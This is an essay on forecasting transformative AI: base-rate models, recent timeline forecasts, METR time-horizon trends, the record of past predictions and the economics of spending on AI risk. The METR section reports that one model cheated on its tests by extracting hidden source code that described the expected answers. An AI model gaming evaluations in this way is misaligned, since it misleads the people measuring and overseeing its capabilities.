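Under Laplace's rule, every event is certain to happen eventually. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed an alternative that assigns a probability to the event never happening. As Wagenmakers and colleagues explain, if that probability starts at 50%, n failures raise it to (n + 1)/(n + 2). Counting each year without AGI as a failure, the probability that AGI never happens would be 98.6% after 70 years.

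Hardly anyone would accept that figure for AGI. It is so high because Laplace's rule made early success almost certain, so when early success doesn't come, "never" looks like a much better explanation. Suppose you start with only a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. Under Laplace's rule, this chance rises to 95% by 2026, and the chance of AGI within ten years falls to 0.7%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, it rises only to 24%, and the chance of AGI within ten years is 2%. Laplace's rule therefore gives a more pessimistic forecast because it starts out more optimistic. Davidson regards this effect as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

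### How much the answer depends on the inputs

Other people might start the count at a different date. Davidson considers 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain became affordable, and 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols. Using his formula, the chances of AGI within ten years of 2026 are:

| Start of the count | p = 1/2 (Laplace) | p = 1/100 | p = 1/300 | p = 1/1,000 |
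|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 27% | 7.4% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1956 | 12% | 5.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| 1650 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

The start date makes a tenfold difference under Laplace's rule but matters much less when p, the starting yearly chance, is small, because a few decades of failure are unsurprising if you expected a long wait. Starting from 1/300, 70 years of failure reduce the yearly chance only to 1/370. Seventy years of failed attempts are therefore weak evidence that AGI is very far off. Someone who puts the chance of AGI in the next ten years at 1% must have expected it to be extremely hard before the research began.

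The choice of reference class matters more. Moving from 1/1,000 to 1/100 changes the estimate for the standard start date by a factor of six, and there is little evidence for choosing a value in that range. Davidson calls all four of his arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He suggested testing the method on a list of technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but had not done so.

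The formula also assumes that each trial has the same chance of success, although AGI probably requires several advances. Davidson tried a version in which AGI needs a number of separate achievements, and kept the chance of success in the first 100 years at 25%. This made success much less likely in the early years and somewhat more likely in the later ones, which raised his estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to between 5% and 7%. This version doesn't assume we know how many achievements are still missing. If we did, the estimate could be far lower. Applying Laplace's rule to each achievement gives a 20% chance by 2036 if one is missing, but only 0.8% if three independent ones are.

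### Progress the formula leaves out

The only result the formula uses is whether the event has happened. Szilard's work on the chain reaction shows how much this can miss. Suppose a physicist had started counting in 1933 and used a first-trial probability of 1/300. At the beginning of 1939, he would have put the chance of an atomic bomb by the end of 1945 at about 2% (7/311). News of fission arrived that January and should have raised his estimate considerably, but the formula has no term for such evidence. This is a single case chosen in hindsight, and the same formula would have done well for a technology that people worked on in 1939 and still don't have.

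Davidson intended his figure as a starting point, to be raised or lowered in light of visible progress towards AGI. In 2021 he thought his near-term figures were too high, because the best systems were plainly far from AGI. Someone who thinks current systems are close to AGI should now raise them instead. Forecasts based on trends, surveys and prediction platforms are meant to take this evidence into account.

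These estimates also assume that the event has not already happened. A newspaper reader in 1907 who counted the years without powered flight would have included several in which the Wrights had been flying. AGI has no agreed test, so people could disagree about whether it exists even if nobody kept it secret. If you think there is a 10% chance that some existing system already meets your definition, your chance of AGI by 2036 is at least 12% (10% plus 2.6% of the remaining 90%). That 10% affects the estimate far more than the choice of reference class does.

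### How to read a skewed distribution

These distributions are skewed, meaning that they have a long tail on one side. The event can't happen before now, but it could happen centuries from now. The figures below are years from 2026:

| | Known rate of 2% | Laplace's rule, 70 failures | p = 1/300, 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely single year (mode) | next year | next year | next year |
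| Chance in that year | 2% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 10% chance by | 5 | 8 | 41 |
| 50% chance by (median) | 34 | 71 | 369 |
| 90% chance by | 114 | 639 | 3,321 |
| Average wait (mean) | 50 | infinite | infinite |

Next year is the most likely single year in every column because the event can first happen in a later year only if it hasn't happened by then. Even so, the event probably won't happen within the next thirty years. For Laplace's rule and for 1/300, the waiting times have a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1, so their averages are infinite. A forecaster asked for the "expected" date therefore has to give a median or a window instead of a mean.

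Many forecasts rise to a peak a few years ahead and then tail off, and these are easier to misread. One example is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, with a median of 10 years and a standard deviation of 1 on the natural logarithmic scale. Its mode, the most likely arrival time, is 3.7 years away, its mean is 16.5 years, and its 80% window runs from 2.8 to 36 years. From this same forecast, one newspaper could report that the technology will most likely arrive in under four years, and another that experts expect it in sixteen. The chance that the technology arrives by the mode is only 16%.

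The median also moves as time passes. Under Laplace's rule, the median date for AGI is 2097 if calculated in 2026. If AGI still hasn't arrived ten years later, the same rule gives 2117. A forecast date can therefore recede by two years for every year that passes even if the forecaster's method stays the same, though critics often mock forecasters whose dates keep receding.

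## What windows are given for transformative AI, and how have earlier ones fared?

Forecasters who account for visible progress towards AGI still disagree by decades. In November 2026, one group expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, while the latest median forecast for AGI from a large panel of experts was 2050.

### Forecasts as they stood in December 2026

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small group known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's newest forecast. Estimates on Metaculus, a forecasting website, fall in the middle; about 1,900 users have estimated when the "first general AI system" will appear.

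The latest dates come from surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) polls a panel of experts as well as superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of forecasts, gives the panel's definition of AGI. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

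Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes on existential risk, gives his window for transformative AI in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He also describes the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast made | Median | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human AI researchers | November 2026 | 2027 | – |
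| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | – |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | early 2026 | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 |
| Metaculus | one system that passes a long Turing test, assembles a model car and does well on exams and programming problems | July 2026 | October 2032 | – |
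| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2026 | 2038 | 2029 to 2126 |
| Erdil | full automation of remote work | 2025 | 2045 | – |
| AI Impacts survey | machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2023 | 2047 | 2027 to centuries ahead |
| FRI experts | AI that outperforms top-10% professionals at non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | April–May 2026 | 2050 | – |
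| AI Impacts survey | machines that could fully automate every occupation | 2023 | 2116 | from 2037 |

Two of these forecasts depend on conditions that headlines often omit. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. FRI's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median chance of that was 80%, according to the institute's June summary. Together, those two medians imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The superforecasters' median, on the same condition, was 2047.

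Some forecasts are also too vague to include in the table. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Lee points out that the prediction includes no definition of AGI, so nobody will be able to say whether it came true.

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

The two rows for the AI Impacts survey show how much wording can matter. Researchers gave medians 69 years apart for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people and when they could do every job, though machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. An earlier AI Impacts survey, in 2016, found a similar gap. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports its medians as 45 years for the task wording and 120 for the job wording.

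Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran a survey in 2018, with 164 complete responses from people at three AI conferences. They avoided the term AGI and asked when AI systems could do a given share of the tasks people are paid for. The median answer was 10 years for half of the tasks, 25 years for 90% and 50 years for 99%. Defining the threshold as 99% of tasks rather than 90% therefore doubled the median forecast.

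Metaculus also has a question about a "weakly general" system, which has to pass easier tests. In July 2026 the median forecast for that question was August 2028, about four years before the median in the table.

Differences in definition don't fully explain the gap between the forecasts, though. The AI Futures Project expects its second milestone, AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, far sooner than the FRI panel expects AGI, even though the milestone is at least as demanding as FRI's definition of AGI. Adjusting for the definitions would therefore widen the gap. Some of it may arise because the FRI panel answered six months earlier, but in the spring the project's dates were already much earlier than the panel's.

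The main disagreement is over how much AI will speed up its own development. In interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers have seen more of the relevant evidence, but they have more reason to believe in their employers' plans.

### What the medians leave out

Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for transformative AI had a median of 2030, which most people would hear as "in about four years". His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that the AI would exist by then. He also gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord divided the same forecast by US presidential terms and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later.

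Ord's own distribution has the same skewed shape but is wider, with about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years. He thinks most people's distributions should be about this wide, because well-informed people disagree strongly about the date, and anyone with a narrow window would have to think it very unlikely that those who disagree see things more clearly. He suggests a mixture of the forecasts that Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave in 2023 as a reasonable starting point.

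This argument works if no forecaster has earned much more trust than the rest. If one group had been right far more often, its window would deserve more weight than the others. Ord's advice therefore depends partly on how well earlier forecasts have done.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

Many forecasts of a short window extend the trend in METR's time horizon, usually measured at a 50% success rate. On that trend, how long would it take the horizon to grow from 16 hours in spring 2026 to a working month?

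A year has about 2,000 working hours, so a month has about 167. Going from 16 hours to 167 is a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings. METR's original data showed a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while more recent estimates are close to four months. The increase would therefore take 24 months at the old pace, until spring 2028, or 14 months at the new one, until mid-2027.

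The result is sensitive to the starting point:

| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | Months, at one per four months | Months, at one per seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success, spring 2026 | 3.4 | 14 | 24 |
| 40 hours at 50% success, September 2026 | 2.1 | 8 | 14 |
| 3 hours at 80% success, April 2026 | 5.8 | 23 | 41 |

The second row uses a newer measurement. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's results on a revised set of tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. That would meet the 40-hour milestone that one of Field and colleagues'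 participants was waiting for.

In the third row, the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%, which moves the date for tasks that take a person a working month to early 2028 at the faster pace and late 2029 at the slower one.

### Why METR warned about its own measurements

METR distrusts results above 16 hours because only five of the 228 tasks in its earlier set were that long, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports. Finding a model's limit requires both tasks it completes and tasks it fails, and there were fewer and fewer tasks that the best models failed. The human completion times were also uncertain, because METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

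METR's estimates had large margins of error even below 16 hours. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that its estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, more than the distance from 16 hours to a working month.

Cheating made the time horizon of the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, even harder to measure. METR (2026) found that the model broke the rules of its tests more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated such runs. The upper figure would mean that a model had already passed the working month in June 2026, but METR did not consider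 any of the figures reliable.

### Why a long task horizon is not a transformation

Even if we could measure horizons perfectly, we would still not know what a given horizon means for the world. METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the results. Lee points out that much real work depends on other people and has changing goals, and that colleagues may disagree about whether someone did it well.

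The horizon also varies with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that for programming work that can be checked easily and with few resources, the horizon is about 20 times METR's figure, while for tasks picked at random inside AI companies it is a third to a half of METR's figure. If those ratios stayed fixed and the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach a working month on the first kind of task about two years before the second.

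METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where nobody can quickly say what a correct answer is.

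Nobody knows which horizon, if any, would be long enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used METR's trend to predict when an AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding. They came to doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to that point, and by August they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds programmers up. In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* had argued that the trend is of little use for predicting when AGI will arrive, but that it is evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The doubling time has since shortened, which weakens the second argument.

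### The report that moved the dates to 2027

In August 2026 Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in his group, gave a 50% chance that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers before 2029. By 10 November everyone in the group thought it would probably happen in 2027. The main reason was a report that METR had published five days earlier after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic.

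METR found that scores on Anthropic's index of AI ability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which agrees with a simple calculation (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). They estimate that this put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

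The group then extended the trend in several ways. One version of its main model gave a median of February 2027, simpler extrapolations gave dates in the second half of 2027, and an estimate based on how much employees said AI helped them gave mid-2028. Most of these estimates rest on data from one company, so they could agree and still be wrong if that data were misleading.

The data warrant caution. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Employees said in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive,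 but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

The acceleration is much harder to see in released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump in spring 2026, with no other change in pace. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that only Anthropic and METR have tested.

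Three months before the revision, the forecasters' most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. That miss is a reason to change the model, as they are doing, and to expect that the new dates may move again.

### Old predictions of human-level AI

People have made confident forecasts about AI since the field began. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. More recently, Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2025 and then by 2026.

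In the best-known study of such predictions, from 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, whether they were made in the 1960s or the 2000s. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's, but AI Impacts later found an error in the data behind that comparison, so that finding should carry little weight.

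The joke that AI is always twenty years away draws on this pattern, but some people expected a longer wait. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series in London. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that most of them expected something like human-level machine intelligence to take 50 years or more, and so far they have been right.

We also can't use old predictions to judge whether forecasters in general are too optimistic. As long as AGI hasn't arrived, every prediction whose date has passed was too early, and we can't yet identify the ones that are too late. Even if half of all forecasters had always been too early and half too late, every failure on record in 2012 would have come from those who were too early.

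### Forecasts of test results have mostly been too slow

Short-range questions avoid this problem because both kinds of error show up. In 2022, FRI held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts on various risks made predictions and tried to change one another's minds. Several predictions were about how well AI would do on particular tests, and FRI scored these in 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results on four AI tests a probability of about 10%, and experts about 25%. AI models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which superforecasters had given about a 2% chance and AI experts about 9%.

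FRI's later panel made the same kind of mistake. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares its forecasts and his own with what happened. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most about AI's abilities:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
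| LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | most of the panel: 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |

Todd has long argued that AGI may come soon, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he acknowledges his own errors, and the tournament supports the same conclusion. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, another forecaster describes expecting a 50% time horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a central range of 15 to 40 hours, and soon deciding that this was too low. By November the best models were at about the top of that range.

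The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers, and their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that a model had solved one. Mathematicians have not yet fully checked the result, and doing so could take years, but according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of less famous open problems by October.

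He offers two explanations for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. A system that goes from 2% to 4% in a year has doubled its score, so the comparable step from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

### Forecasts of effects have been more mixed

Forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI companies' revenue and the use of AI at work would grow. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion in July. The panel expected people to use AI for about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%.

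Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Some AI products did worse than their makers hoped. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes disappointing results from AI agents for web browsing and shopping, though agents for coding and research improved quickly. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic overall. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promise within six months takes six to 18 months.

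People who forecast test results underestimated how quickly models would improve, but forecasts of little economic change were accurate. A model can improve rapidly at tasks with clear answers before firms learn to rely on it for anything else. Still, a correct GDP forecast for 2026 is weak evidence about 2035, because economic effects usually come later than the technology behind them.

### Grading AI 2027

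*AI 2027* gives month-by-month details, so its authors and critics have been able to compare it with events. In February 2026 its authors estimated that progress had run at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace. Second Thoughts pointed out that this average combined very different results. The speed-up AI gave researchers was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while revenue was 80% of the predicted level. The overall score was mostly due to measures such as test results and data centre construction.

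The comparison then changed quickly. By August the authors estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was by then earning around $65 billion. In November the authors concluded that the speed-up from AI, the weakest part of the February grading, was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI began to help researchers much more within a few months, or at least one of the two measurements was poor. The gradings may also have measured slightly different things, and the authors were grading their own work.

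In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario followed Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing. By the time they published it, that median had moved later and 2027 had become an early but plausible case, though readers often treat it as the date the authors predicted for AGI. Ord expected people to dismiss the authors if 2027 passed without incident, which would have been unfair because the scenario was meant as an illustration. In the November forecast, however, the authors now say that a particular milestone will probably arrive in 2027, so they will have been wrong if it doesn't and nobody has deliberately slowed development.

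### Medians that move in both directions

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's model predicted an automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, according to the Japanese technology editor 一色 in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that median to mid-2028, and the November forecast moved the group's dates earlier again. Within a year, the group's forecasts had gone from well after 2027 back to 2027.

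The median Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away in 2020 to about five years away in 2025. By early 2026 it had moved later, to 2033, with a 25% chance by 2029, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). In July 2026 the Metaculus median was October 2032. TechBullion also gives 2040 as the median of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but the published figure is 2047.

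People who respond sensibly to news should move their estimates a little in both directions, because anyone who knows today that they will raise an estimate next month should raise it now. A long slide in one direction is more suspicious. The forecasters of 2020 may have met one large surprise after another, but they probably reacted too slowly to the first ones. A later reversal of two or three years is small by comparison and doesn't show that the whole slide was a mistake.

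### Using the record for windows that are still open

Forecasts of test results and forecasts of AGI can be wrong for different reasons, so the size of the errors in short forecasts may be a poor guide to correcting long ones. Todd expected AI to need about five years to reach 97% on FrontierMath, and it reached 94% in just over one. Shortening the FRI panel's 24-year wait for AGI by the same factor would give about five years. But a panel that misjudged a mathematics test may still be right that people will be slow to trust AI with work nobody can easily check.

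In its tournament, FRI found no clear relation between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Accuracy over three years was therefore little help in choosing between forecasters who disagreed about the rest of the century. The record is more useful for dates over the next few years, and people who expected rapid progress on tasks with clear answers have been more accurate so far. That is a reason to give early arrival more weight than expert surveys do, but not to adopt the AI Futures Project's dates outright.

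The record can't show whether the windows are the right width. If forecasters are well calibrated, about eight in ten of their 80% windows will contain the true date, but checking this takes many windows that have closed, and transformative AI is only one event. The outcome fell within Todd's stated range for only three of his five formal forecasts, and five cases are too few to tell overconfidence from bad luck.

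Some windows will still be much easier to test than others. Dario Amodei said in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. That could be read as a 95% chance by the end of 2030, compared with about 20% on Ord's view. Ignoring the difference between their definitions, the arrival of such AI by then would shift the odds towards Amodei's view by a factor of almost 5, while its absence would shift them towards Ord's by a factor of 16. Ord's window would barely change if the AI didn't arrive, because he already thought that more likely.

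## Does a small chance of very large change justify preparing?

Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. The chance that it arrives that soon and also ends in disaster must be smaller. Whether a government should spend money on such a chance also depends on the size of the loss and on what the money can achieve. Preparing pays when

cost < probability of the disaster × loss if it happens × share of the loss that preparing prevents.

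Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening and would cost $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. A programme that prevents 1% of the expected loss, for example by lowering the chance from 1% to 0.99%, is worth up to $10 billion. A tenfold change in any one factor has the same effect on the result:

| Factor | Range | Spending justified | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|
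| Probability | 0.1% to 10% | $1 billion to $100 billion | forecasts, surveys, near misses |
| Loss | $10 trillion to $1,000 trillion | $1 billion to $100 billion | past disasters, the value people put on their lives |
| Share prevented | 0.1% to 10% | $1 billion to $100 billion | mostly judgement |

The right figure is $10 million if all three factors are ten times too high, and $10 trillion if all three are ten times too low.

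The share of the harm that preparation would prevent is often the least known quantity, although people argue most about the probability. To measure that share, you would have to compare disasters that people had prepared for with similar ones they hadn't, which you can't do for a kind of disaster that has never happened. The share can be zero if the money pays for research that nobody uses, or negative if companies take more risks because they feel protected.

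The rule also treats a certain loss of $10 billion as equivalent to a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100 trillion. Most people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid the gamble, as they do when they insure a house. If the other figures are right, $10 billion is therefore on the low side.

### What governments would pay by their own rules

Governments already put a price on small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to save one life on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and US agencies set it at about $10 million to $12 million.

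Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the same method to events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% a century or, if the risk is constant, 1.85% a decade. They then list measures that the United States could take over ten years, such as monitoring waste water for new pathogens and paying for research on AI safety. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The value of that reduction follows in three steps:

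- A catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average.
- At $7 million each, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting this at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a standard value of life and a lower discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on concern for future generations.

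The weak point is the estimate that the measures would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of possible worlds that fit what we know, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This is plausible, but they don't derive it from evidence. On their cautious assumptions, the measures must reduce the risk by about 0.06 percentage points to break even, so the estimate has little room for error unless their less cautious figures are right.

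Their result also applies to the list as a whole. The costs they itemise come to about $320 billion, with about $300 billion for pandemic measures and at most $10 billion for AI, so the list could pass the test even if the money for AI achieved nothing. But on the same cautious assumptions, spending $10 billion on AI would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000.

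### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, asked the same question about AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of around 0.3% and led the United States to give up about 4% of its GDP. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

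In his model, people choose how much of their income to spend on safety over the next decade. At the end of the decade AI either kills everyone or doesn't, and the survivors enjoy the rest of their lives. The model assumes that companies will develop AI whatever people spend. If n is total spending, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

remaining risk = r × [(1 − f) + f × (1 − e)^n],

where r is the risk without any spending, f is the fraction of it that money can remove at all, and e is the part of that fraction that one full year of GDP would remove. Jones's starting values are 1% for r and 50% for both f and e. People then do best by spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also changed the assumptions one at a time:

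| Change from the starting values | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year of GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values, including an initial risk anywhere between 0 and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. In the remaining third it was almost always zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. A government has to choose one level without knowing which simulation resembles the real world, so the 8.1% average isn't a recommendation.

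The figure for what spending a year's GDP on safety would achieve is a guess, because no country has spent anything like that amount. With Jones's starting values, removing 1% of the risk costs about 3% of a year's GDP, or around $850 billion for the United States. In the example at the start of this section, the assumed cost of the same reduction was $10 billion. If the first safety measures are much cheaper than Jones assumes, some spending is worthwhile at much lower levels of risk.

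Jones also doesn't list any projects that could absorb the money, which at 8% of US GDP would be more than $2 trillion a year. His results support the claim that present spending is too low more strongly than they support any particular percentage. Even 1% of US GDP would be about $290 billion a year, far more than anyone now spends on AI safety.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives similarly large numbers. It finds that even at a risk of around 1%, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger. But it compares a world with the risk to a world without it, so 10% is what the planner would give up for complete safety, which no programme can offer.

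### Weitzman's dismal theorem

These calculations stay finite because Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, puts a finite value on a life. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed that without such a limit, the amount people would give up today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the distant future can be infinite. He called this result the dismal theorem.

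1. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. With a commonly used level of risk aversion (a coefficient of 2), it becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves.
2. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. People have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations.
3. To allow for this, they average over many bell curves of different widths. The result is a Student's t distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails.
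4. Far enough out in the lower tail, the value of an extra unit rises faster than the probability falls. The total therefore has no upper limit.

A numerical example illustrates the fourth step. A fall in consumption to about one 485-millionth of today's level is twice as far on a logarithmic scale as a fall to 1/22,000. If the density of the tail shrinks with the tenth power of distance, the deeper fall is about 1,000 times less likely, but an extra unit of consumption would then be worth about 485 million times as much. More data make the tail thinner, but with any finite amount of data, the rise in value still outweighs the drop in probability for deep enough falls. With a bell curve of known width, the probability always shrinks fast enough to keep the total finite.

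People would starve long before consumption fell that low, so Weitzman adds a floor. He ties it to a parameter like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation. If this value is 100 times annual consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%. The floor makes the total finite, but an extra unit of consumption is worth 100 times as much at the 0.1% floor as at the 1% floor. A cost-benefit analysis can therefore depend mainly on a number that nobody knows how to choose. Weitzman describes the theorem as a strong form of a "generalized precautionary principle" for dangers with no known limit.

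### Nordhaus's conditions

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009). He concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. He explained these conditions further in a discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010).

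One condition is that the tail must be fat enough for the level of risk aversion. Suppose that each time consumption halves, the chance of falling that low becomes eight times smaller, while an extra unit of consumption becomes four times as valuable. Each halving then adds half as much as the last to the expected value of an extra unit, so that expected value is finite even though the tail is fat. If the chance became only four times smaller and an extra unit became eight times as valuable, each halving would add twice as much as the last, and the expected value would be unlimited.

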